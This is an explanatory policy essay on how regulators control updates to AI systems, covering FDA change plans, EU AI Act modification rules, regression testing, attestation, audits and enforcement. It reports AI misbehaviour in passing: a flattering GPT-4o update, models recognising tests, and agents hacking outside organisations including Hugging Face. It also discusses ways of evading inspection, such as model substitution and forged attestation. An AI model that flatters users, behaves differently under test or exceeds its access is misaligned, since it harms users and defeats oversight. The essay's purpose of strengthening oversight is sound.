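A US manufacturer normally needs new clearance for a medical device if a change could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. A manufacturer that regularly retrains its software could therefore have to submit an application for every version. In December 2022 Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with the device. The manufacturer may then make the planned changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

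The FDA explained what it expects for AI in guidance finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025. The plan has three parts. The right-hand column of the table gives a hypothetical one for the example agent.

| Part of the plan | What the FDA expects | Example agent |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Specific changes that the manufacturer can test | Retrain the model every quarter on new invoices in the same three languages |
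| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release each version, with pass marks set in advance | At most four errors on 10,000 fresh invoices and none on 300 that announce new bank details; keep the old version ready |
| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together | Compare with the original version, and test with the checker and payment tool connected |

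If a new version fails a test in the protocol, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release that version. The ordinary rules apply to any change outside the plan. The FDA also generally expects the device to keep its intended use, so a manufacturer could not use a plan to turn software that detects strokes into software that recommends treatment.

Section 515C contains a useful protection against gradual drift. Many devices reach the US market because their manufacturers show that they are substantially equivalent to an older device. The statute allows this comparison only with the version the FDA originally cleared or approved, not one the manufacturer later changed under a plan. Otherwise, a competitor could use a device that already differed from the one the FDA examined as its starting point, and then get approval for one that differed even more.

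By mid-2025 the FDA's public list had more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, but only a small minority had an authorised plan. Many of the devices reached the market before Congress passed section 515C, so the low share doesn't show that manufacturers dislike the scheme. It is also weak evidence about safety, because the number of plans doesn't measure how many updates manufacturers have made under them or how patients fared afterwards.

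The main practical difference from the AI Act is that an outside authority reads the plan before anyone uses it. The scheme suits a device with one task and measurable results. It is less suited to language-model products, where the most common large change is a new model from the supplier. The provider can't describe a model that doesn't exist yet. It could write a plan that permits "any model that passes these tests", but that would work only if the tests cover what the new model might do differently.

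### Changes to general-purpose models

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from high-risk systems. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A firm that modifies someone else's model can become a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, an indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third as much training compute as the original model.

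Meta's Llama 3.1 shows how high this threshold is. Further training doesn't normally alter the number of weights, so a third of the compute means roughly a third of the tokens, which is 5 trillion for a model trained on 15 trillion. Suppose the invoice company fine-tunes the model on 20,000 invoices of 500 tokens each. That is 10 million tokens, and

10⁷ / (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁷

or less than a millionth of the original training. The company would have to train on its invoices about 500,000 times to reach the threshold. If a modifier can't find out or estimate the original compute, the guidelines substitute a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other.

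The Commission acknowledged that few modifications would currently reach the one-third threshold. A high threshold is reasonable for duties such as publishing a summary of training data, which would be excessive for every firm that adapts a model. A new provider's duties are also generally limited to its own modification. But compute is a poor measure of whether a modification is safe. The experiment in which training on insecure code led a model to suggest hiring a hitman used only about 6,000 examples, and connecting a model to a payment tool uses no training compute at all. The threshold also seems to overlook the combined effect of successive modifications. If three firms in turn each added 30% of the original compute, the final model would have had almost twice as much training as the original, but none of the firms would have reached the threshold.

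Schnurr raises a further problem for firms that modify a model only for their own use. A recital to the Act indicates that the duties don't apply to purely internal processes, as long as the process is not essential to a product or service for others, people's rights are unaffected and the model does not pose systemic risk. A model first used internally may later become essential to a service for customers, and the firm could then fall outside this exemption even though it never supplies the model to anyone.

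California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires a developer to publish a report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the original run and any later fine-tuning or other material modifications. The report covers matters such as intended uses and restrictions, and the largest developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, takes largely the same approach.

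California's law requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to require a new report, because the law itself does not define "substantially modified". Each developer sets its own threshold, as a reactor operator partly does when judging its own changes, but outsiders can read the threshold and complain if the developer ignores it. A firm that only fine-tunes a frontier model would usually have no duty under the law, which applies to developers that themselves use, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ operations in training.

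### Why a change to a learned component spreads

All these rules require someone to work out what a change affects. This is easy for the permission checker. If the company raises the limit from €5,000 to €6,000, the change affects only payments between those two amounts.

Training behaves differently because many cases share the same weights. A very simple model might score an invoice by adding up one weight for each of the invoice's features. Invoice A is in German and shows a discount. Invoice B is in German and shows no discount. The model scores A too low, so training raises the two weights that A uses by 0.1 each. A's score goes up by 0.2 as intended, but B's also goes up by 0.1 because B is in German too, even though nobody trained the model on B or meant to change its score.

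More generally, if *x* lists the features of the corrected case and *x*′ those of another case, one training step changes the other case's score by

*c* × (*x* · *x*′)

where *c* is the size of the correction and the dot product measures how much the two cases have in common. Only cases with no overlap are unaffected. In a neural network, the overlap depends on how each weight influences each output, and with billions of shared weights almost every pair of cases overlaps a little. Most of the effects are too small to change an answer, but some answers were already close to changing.

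This weakens a principle that keeps change control manageable in other industries. Under the Blue Guide, a manufacturer doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects that a change doesn't affect, and US aviation rules limit the work to the change and the areas it affects. After retraining, a provider can reliably identify the unaffected areas only by testing them.

### Cases that an update breaks

Suppose the example agent's provider tests an old and a new version of the language model on the same 1,000 invoices. The old version makes 100 errors and the new one makes 80. The improvement comes from two opposite effects:

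| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 870 | 30 |
| **Old version wrong** | 50 | 50 |

The update corrected errors on 50 invoices and introduced errors on 30 others. The new version is better overall, and the difference is probably not luck. If the update were equally likely to correct an error or introduce one, a gap of at least 20 would arise in only about one in 30 such comparisons. But more than a third of the remaining errors are new, and anyone who saw only the total for each version would not know about them.

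New errors can do more harm than old ones because people have learned where the old ones occur. Say that 90 of the original 100 errors were on handwritten invoices, so the accounts staff check every handwritten invoice themselves. Ten errors a batch get past them. The update fixes 45 errors on handwritten invoices and 5 on printed ones, but all 30 new errors are on printed invoices. The number that get past the staff is now

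10 − 5 + 30 = 35

so undetected errors have more than tripled although the model is 20% better. Bansal and colleagues demonstrated this effect in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), where an update that made an AI adviser more accurate could still make people who relied on it perform worse.

Researchers have measured broken cases in real models. In *Positive-Congruent Training* (2021), Yan and colleagues replaced a standard image classifier with a larger one, and the error rate fell from about 30% to about 25%. Yet on about 4% of all the images, the old classifier was right and the new one was wrong. In *MUSCLE* (2024), Echterhoff and colleagues found the same kind of regression in language models and developed a training method that reduced newly broken cases by up to 40% in an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2. Developers can therefore reduce the problem, though not remove it.

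Updates can also break the connection between components. Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared two versions of GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). The share of its answers to programming problems that ran without editing fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, mostly because the June version wrapped its code in extra markup. With the markup removed, 70% of the June answers ran. The newer model wrote better code, but a product that passed its output straight to another program would have stopped working.

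In a more recent case, in April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and endorsed doubtful decisions. According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, and the combination might have caused the problem. Standard tests and a trial with a small group of users had given good results. Some expert testers had felt that the model behaved slightly oddly, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

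Changes outside the model can have equally large effects. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages for several hours. The company blamed an update to the instructions and code around the model, not the model itself. A rule that counted only new weights as a modification would not have covered that update.

A regulator could respond by requiring providers that compare two versions to report how many cases the update fixed and how many it broke, with separate counts for the cases that matter most. This takes almost no extra work, because the provider already has to run both versions on the same test. The rule could also limit the share of critical cases that an update may break. For example, if the old version handled 300 invoices with new bank details correctly and the update breaks none of them, the provider can claim, by the rule of three, that the update breaks fewer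 than 1 in 100 such invoices.

### Small updates that add up

A series of updates can change a system a great deal even if each one is small. Suppose the retailer retrains its hiring system every month, and each new version may shift the share of older applicants on the shortlist by up to 0.3 percentage points from the previous version. If the shifts go up and down at random, they will mostly cancel out, and the total after a year will typically be about 0.3 × √12, or 1 point. But if recent data keep pushing the system in one direction, the share could fall by

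12 × 0.3 = 3.6 points

without any month's update looking important. The second pattern is quite plausible for a hiring system. Its own shortlists influence who gets hired, and the next round of training may treat those people as examples of good applicants.

Schnurr proposes periodic reassessments of whether a series of minor updates adds up to a substantial modification. They would be a safeguard for a fairly permissive rule that normally leaves routine updates outside the regime, and he says regulators should weigh them against the extra compliance burden. CERRE, the think tank that published his paper, received support or input for the paper's series from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, though the paper states that the members are not responsible for its contents. Companies that often update AI products would still benefit from the permissive rule, so it matters that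 the safeguard is effective.

To detect small changes that add up, the reassessment has to compare the current version with the approved baseline. A comparison with last month's version would show a shift of only 0.3 points every time. The provider also has to keep the baseline in working form, or at least keep its answers to a fixed set of cases. This is difficult when the model belongs to a supplier, since developers regularly retire old versions, and some let a product name point to whichever version is newest. The written agreement that the AI Act requires between providers and suppliers could guarantee a fixed version, notice before its withdrawal and enough time to test a replacement.

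The law could also limit how long anyone can rely on an old assessment, as the AI Act does in a few places. Certificates from notified bodies last at most four or five years, depending on the type of system. High-risk systems released before the new rules apply are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. But most high-risk systems on the Act's list never receive a certificate, so no expiry date applies to them.

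### Delay and drift

A strict rule keeps known faults in use while the provider waits for approval. Suppose a flaw in the example agent lets through five fraudulent payments a month and a repair would reduce this to one. If approval takes three months, the delay costs 12 fraudulent payments. Review is still worthwhile if it prevents enough harm from bad updates, which requires

*q* × *r* × *H* > 12

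where *q* is the chance that an update contains a serious new fault, *r* is the chance that the review finds it, and *H* is the number of bad payments the fault would otherwise cause before somebody noticed. If one update in ten has such a fault and review finds 80% of them, *H* has to exceed 150. The figures are invented, but the comparison shows what a regulator needs to know.

It also shows how a provider can earn more freedom. If it releases an update to 5% of its customers first, compares the results and can return to the old version within an hour, *H* becomes much smaller and prior review adds little. OpenAI returned to an old version when it withdrew the GPT-4o update, but ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, and the update reached a great many of them in three days. These methods don't work for irreversible harm, or for a fault too rare to show up among the first 5% of customers.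 An authority therefore has good reason to require advance approval for a change that gives an agent access to a power grid.

A new version of the language model can change which payments the agent proposes, but the permission checker's limits still apply. Changing the checker, the payment tool's permissions or the list of components that hold the bank credentials, however, changes how much the worst failure could cost. A sensible rule would therefore let the provider replace the model after passing the agreed tests and reporting what the new version broke, but require prior approval for any change that widens what the model can access. An inspector can check whether access has widened by comparing the configuration files from before and after the change. For urgent repairs, the provider could act immediately if the change only narrowed the agent's powers or restored an approved version,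 and send the authority its evidence afterwards.

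## Inspection, auditors and penalties

Suppose an authority approved the example agent in March, and an inspector visits the company in October. The company shows the inspector the approval and says nothing has changed. The inspector must check whether the agent now paying invoices matches the approved baseline, and the authority needs some power to act if it doesn't.

### Documents and logs

The company's own paperwork is the weakest evidence because it doesn't prove that engineers built the system as described or left it unchanged. This applies to a diagram that shows every payment passing through the permission checker, and to a signed declaration that names the model version. Documents are still useful because they commit the company to a definite claim. If the diagram omits a second route to the bank, the authority can penalise the company for a false statement without having to prove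 harm.

In November 2026 several campaign groups and researchers, including Stuart Russell, complained to EU leaders that the most demanding duties in the EU's rules for the most advanced models depend on what providers declare about themselves. Uuk reports that they asked for the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

Logs are better evidence because they record individual events, but the company could rewrite them before the inspector arrives. A *hash chain* makes this detectable. Each entry *eᵢ* gets a value that depends on the entry and on the value before it:

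*hᵢ* = H(*hᵢ*₋₁, *eᵢ*)

Here H is the hash function. Altering an entry changes every later value, so if the company sends the latest value to the authority each night, it can't secretly change that day's entries afterwards.

The chain does not reveal a payment that nobody logged, so the inspector also needs the bank statement. The chain also doesn't ensure that the entries are true. If the software copies "model version 4.2" from a settings file, the log will still show 4.2 after the supplier switches to 4.3.

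### Testing the running system

An inspector with access to the agent can send it invoices and compare its proposals with those of the approved version. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin made a similar comparison between answers from 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models and answers from the weights that Meta had published. Eleven of the services gave answers from a measurably different distribution. This shows that a product name is poor evidence of what is running, though it does not prove bad faith, because compressing a model to save money can cause such a difference.

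The method needs a trusted copy of the approved model for comparison. If the model is proprietary, there may be no such copy outside the developer. Hadfield points out that outsiders then find it hard to tell whether the developer changed the model after an evaluation, or which model received a particular prompt.

A provider might also use the approved model for most invoices and a cheaper one for the rest. If it does this for 5% of invoices, and the inspector can always recognise the cheaper model's work, a random sample of 60 invoices will expose the substitution with probability

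1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

But if the provider can recognise the inspector's invoices, the probability may be close to zero. Test invoices should therefore come through the ordinary channel, from suppliers the company has no reason to suspect.

For high-risk systems, Article 74 of the AI Act gives authorities access to the documentation and the training data, remotely if necessary. They can demand source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other tests and audits have proved insufficient. Leaving source code until last makes sense for the example agent's language model, whose code reveals little. But it seems the checker's code should come first, since reading a few hundred lines may be the quickest way to find out what the checker does.

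### Fingerprints of weights and settings

The inspector could compute a hash of the model's weights and compare it with the one in the approved baseline. This is practical even for a large model. At two bytes per weight, Llama 3.1 takes up 810 gigabytes, and a computer that reads two gigabytes a second can hash it in about seven minutes. The developer can also give an authority the hash without handing over the weights.

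The baseline needs separate hashes for the prompt, the checker's code, the payment tool's permissions and the network settings. A hash of the weights alone would not detect someone raising the payment limit from €5,000 to €50,000. Separate hashes also show the inspector which component changed, but not how much the change matters, because altering a single weight and retraining the whole model both produce a mismatch.

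The main gap is that the file on the disk may not be the file in use. The company could keep the approved model on one server and send its invoices to another server running a different model. If the supplier runs the model, the company never sees the weights, so the supplier would have to sign each response together with the hash of the model that produced it. The company would then have to trust the supplier's software to report the right hash.

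### Hardware that attests to its software

*Remote attestation* narrows this gap by having a chip report what it is running. It works roughly as follows:

1. As the server starts, a protected part of the processor hashes each piece of software before it runs, and combines the results into a single value.
2. The inspector sends the server a fresh random number, so that the company can't replay an old answer.
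3. The processor signs the value and the random number with a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified.
4. The inspector checks the signature and compares the value with the approved baseline.

The program that loads the model also has to hash the weights. Otherwise the signature covers only the software around them.

Intel and AMD sell server processors with the basic technology built in, and Nvidia has offered it in AI chips since the H100. Apple uses it in Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI requests from its customers' devices. Apple publishes hashes of the server software, and a device sends its data only to a server that attests that it is running a published version.

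These products mainly protect customers from whoever operates the server. An inspector has a harder problem because the operator is the suspect and has physical access to the hardware. In *TEE.fail* (2025), researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix attached equipment costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory. They extracted attestation keys from current Intel and AMD systems and could then forge signed attestations, including those for Nvidia's chips. Chip makers generally exclude physical attacks from their security promises. Attestation, which the AI Act does not require, is therefore mature enough in 2026 to catch careless changes and remote tampering, but an authority would also need seals, cameras or unannounced visits to catch a determined operator.

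For the example agent, attesting to the checker would probably be more useful than attesting to the model. The bank could issue a short-lived payment credential only to a server that attests that it is running the approved checker. If somebody installed a checker that passed everything, the server would get no credential and the payments would stop without an inspector visiting. This would not help if the approved checker were badly designed.

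### Volkswagen's emissions software

A manufacturer can deceive the regulator with a product that exactly matches its approved version. Volkswagen fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test. In the laboratory, a car runs on rollers and follows a fixed pattern of speeds, and the steering wheel barely moves. When the software detected these conditions, it ran the pollution controls fully. On the road, some models emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. Checking a hash of the software would not have exposed the deception, because the cars on the road ran the same software as the cars in the test.

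Engineers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring emissions during ordinary driving. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, had commissioned them to test three diesel cars with portable instruments. In their tests, reported in 2014, a Volkswagen Jetta exceeded the US limit by a factor of 15 to 35, and a Passat by a factor of 5 to 20. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulator tested the updated cars and still found high emissions. The regulator and the US Environmental Protection Agency then made clear that they would not approve the 2016 diesel models without an explanation, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted what it had done. In 2017 it agreed to pay $4.3 billion in US criminal and civil penalties, on top of the much larger cost of buying back and repairing cars.

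Researchers later found the mechanism in the code, which stored curves of distance against time that matched the official tests (Contag et al., 2017, *How They Did It*). They wrote a program to search for such curves and found them in more than 400 of about 900 software versions. An inspector can't search a language model's weights in this way, and some advanced models can recognise tests without being programmed to, so it is better to measure ordinary use. For the example agent, an inspector could compare the rate of wrong payments in the bank statements with the rate in the official test, and investigate if the difference is large.

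### Letting the manufacturer inspect itself

Regulators rarely have enough staff to do all this work themselves. US law lets the FAA delegate certification tasks to manufacturers through Organization Designation Authorization. A company's own employees examine its designs and decide, on the FAA's behalf, whether they comply. These employees know the aircraft better than most outsiders do. In 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that taking back all of the delegated work would require about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion.

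The obvious criticism is that the manufacturer pays the people who check it. When Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees in this role. In a 2016 Boeing survey that House investigators obtained, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure. By the end of the programme, the FAA had delegated most of the certification plans for the MAX.

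The scheme's best safeguard is probably the FAA's ability to withdraw a power it has delegated. In 2019 it stopped Boeing from issuing the final airworthiness certificate for each new MAX. It began to return that task only in September 2025, when it let Boeing issue certificates in alternate weeks.

An AI authority would be more tempted to delegate, since most people who understand the leading models work for the firms that build them. It should delegate only those checks that its own staff can repeat on a sample. If none of its staff can tell whether a safety evaluation is sound, the authority can't credibly threaten to take back the power to do evaluations.

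### Who pays the auditor

Independent auditors can have the same conflict of interest if the firms they examine choose and pay them. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this at 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particulate pollution limit, but 59% did. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and re-tested some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

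Auditing an AI system is harder than measuring emissions from a chimney, so the effect may differ in size. The incentives are much the same, though, and random assignment costs little.

Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed *regulatory markets*. A government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. It would then license private firms to turn these outcomes into technical requirements and check that developers meet them. Each developer would choose a licensed firm. This could bring in expertise that governments lack, but developers would have reason to choose the most lenient firm. The government would need to re-test the firms' results and revoke licences, which would require some of the same expertise.

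The law comes closer to the arrangement in Gujarat for the few high-risk systems overseen by the AI Office, the European Commission department that enforces part of the AI Act. If such a system needs an outside assessment, the Commission entrusts the work to a notified body, according to the text published by the Future of Life Institute. The provider still pays that body directly.

### State laws and voluntary audits in America

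The Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act covers the development of advanced models as well as their release. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, explains that the Act controls development indirectly, through assessments of the risks of internal use and a yearly third-party audit. Its main disclosure duties still begin when a developer deploys a model. The Act regulates process, so a developer would choose how to isolate a model during testing, though an auditor might well examine the method.

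California also enacted a law on AI audits in 2026. It already had the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which since January has required the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, explain how they use outside assessors, and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. They must normally report a critical safety incident within 15 days, and the penalty for a breach can reach $1 million. As first enacted, the Act did not require an audit or prescribe an architecture.

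In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could see what a model can connect to during training, which few auditors of finished products see. But a pledge gives the evaluator no power to order a change, and the company can presumably end the arrangement if it dislikes the findings.

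On 29 September, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the one-page document commits each company to internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent outside evaluator and board oversight. The controls should stop models from hacking or gaining unintended access to technical systems. This commitment is closer to a rule on architecture than most of the state rules are, because it concerns connections, but it doesn't require any particular barrier. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document names no common auditor or testing method. The accord is also voluntary, and Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that it creates no new legal requirements.

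### European powers and how the Commission has used them

The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, and if these are insufficient it can evaluate the model itself. It can then require the provider to reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fines under the Act depend on the breach:

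| Breach | Maximum fine (usually the higher figure) |
|---|---|
| Selling or using a prohibited AI system | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| Breaking the rules for high-risk systems | €15 million or 3% |
| Breaking the rules for general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% |
| Giving an authority false information about an AI system | €7.5 million or 1% |

How much a fine deters depends on the chance of being caught. For example, a company with a turnover of €10 billion might save €50 million by leaving out a required control. If the maximum fine is 3% of turnover, the company risks a fine of up to €300 million. At a 10% chance of detection, the expected fine is €30 million, which is less than the saving. At a 20% chance, it is €60 million, which is more than the saving. Better inspection can therefore deter as much as a higher fine.

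Withdrawal from the market can cost more than either. If a fifth of the company's turnover comes from Europe, it loses about €167 million for each month it can't sell there, so two months would cost more than the maximum fine. Withdrawal also harms customers more, which makes an authority reluctant to use the power. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

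So far the Commission seems to have used only the first of its powers. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. One set concerned security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. The AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, which may be valuable because an engineer can reveal a connection that the official documents leave out.

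In October, Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked outside organisations. Constantin (2026), who had not independently confirmed the report, wrote in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found them insufficient. By late November, the Commission had asked for more information, including how many incidents had occurred and what the companies had changed since. It does not appear to have imposed any fine, restriction or recall under these powers by early December.

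One provision with the highest fines refers to architecture. Since 2 December, the Act has banned systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers a system not intended for this if its "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make such output foreseeable and reproducible, and it lacks adequate safeguards. A provider could therefore break the law by giving the public access to an image model without a working filter. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission questioned app stores and platforms about such software under a different law, the Digital Services Act, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

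These powers would have little effect on the example agent. A national authority would supervise it, because the AI Office mainly handles systems whose provider also developed the model. The agent is probably not high-risk, so if its provider removed the checker, the company's contract and ordinary liability law would matter more than the AI Act.

### Open weights

An authority can order a developer to stop distributing a model's weights, but the developer can't recall copies it has already released. Anyone with a copy can still run the model, train it further and connect it to whatever they like. A list of banned hashes would not help much, since changing a single weight produces a new hash.

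The AI Act gives open-source models lighter duties, mainly a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, unless they pose systemic risk (Uuk, 2026, *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*). Open-source models that pose systemic risk are subject to the full duties before and after release. The decision to release is therefore the last point at which the law has much control over the model itself.

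The law can still regulate what people connect an open model to. If banks accept payments only from an approved checker, it doesn't matter whether the model behind the checker is open or proprietary. But someone who uses an open model on their own computer to write malicious software doesn't have to pass any such check. The case for restricting release is therefore stronger for models that are dangerous without any connection to a regulated service.

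### Models that never leave the developer

Much of the AI Act applies when a provider puts a model on the market, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before then. The agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in an OpenAI test. Constantin reports that lawyers think this exemption means the Act does not cover testing. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that companies cannot assume a model is exempt because they keep it in-house. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that developers might not have to report future ones.

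The Commission's view is broader. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). A court may eventually have to decide, but a legislature could settle the question sooner by making the duties start with development, as Illinois has partly done. Nuclear law has no comparable gap, because a research reactor needs a licence even if nobody sells its electricity.

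### Providers abroad

The AI Act can apply to companies outside the EU if they offer their systems there or people in the EU use the output, as Mondaq's *AI Act Beyond The EU* explains. Evidence held outside the EU is harder to obtain. By May 2026, before its new powers began, the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model without getting access to it, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission can now demand access to a model offered in the EU, but its inspectors still can't enter an American data centre without American cooperation. Remote attestation would be particularly useful in such cases, although a physical attack on the hardware would be hardest to detect from another continent.

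Penalties on foreign firms can also cause diplomatic disputes. President Trump threatened retaliation after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, as Joana Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The authority's most reliable power is over its own market, where it can tell domestic banks, hospitals and cloud companies what they may buy.

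### Registering models and agents

Hadfield's proposed register relies on this power over buyers. Developers of the most advanced models would tell the government how much computing power and data they used, what tests they had run and what risks they knew of. They would not have to pass any test, and the government would keep the information confidential. A buyer's software could check the registration every time it called the model. A foreign developer that refused to register would lose its customers even if no inspector could reach it.

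Agents would have a register too, so that someone who loses money to an agent could find out whom to sue, just as a company's registration gives a court an address for legal papers. British regulators asked a related question in a consultation that closed in August 2026: how to verify that an agent is authorised to act for its user, including when it approves transactions (Wright, 2026, *AI Round-Up*).

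Registration has drawbacks even if it involves no test. Developers would have to disclose commercial secrets, and a confidential government file on the most capable models would be an attractive target for spies. Small buyers would have another check to perform, though software could do most of it. A political objection is that a register can turn into a licensing system, because a government that can suspend a model can set conditions for allowing it back into use. Hadfield would regard later rules as part of the register's purpose, so people who oppose licensing have reason to be wary.

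Open-weight models are a further difficulty. Hadfield treats them as outside the register for now because they are considerably smaller than GPT-4. This is doubtful if size is measured by training compute, since Llama 3.1's estimated 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP is about twice Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. If a company downloads such a model and runs it internally, there is no seller, and there may be nobody else to check that the model is registered.

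A registration number, like a car's number plate, is also weak proof of identity. The example agent's provider could register one version and run another under the same number, or a fraudster could copy the number. Before accepting a payment, the bank would need the agent to prove its identity with a cryptographic key and to attest to its checker.

Suspending a model everywhere at once could also do harm. Thousands of companies may depend on it, so suppliers could go unpaid and hospitals could lose software they rely on. A regulator that foresees this may hesitate to act. It could use the power more readily if it could suspend only particular permissions, such as making payments, so that customers could keep read-only uses running while they switched to another model.
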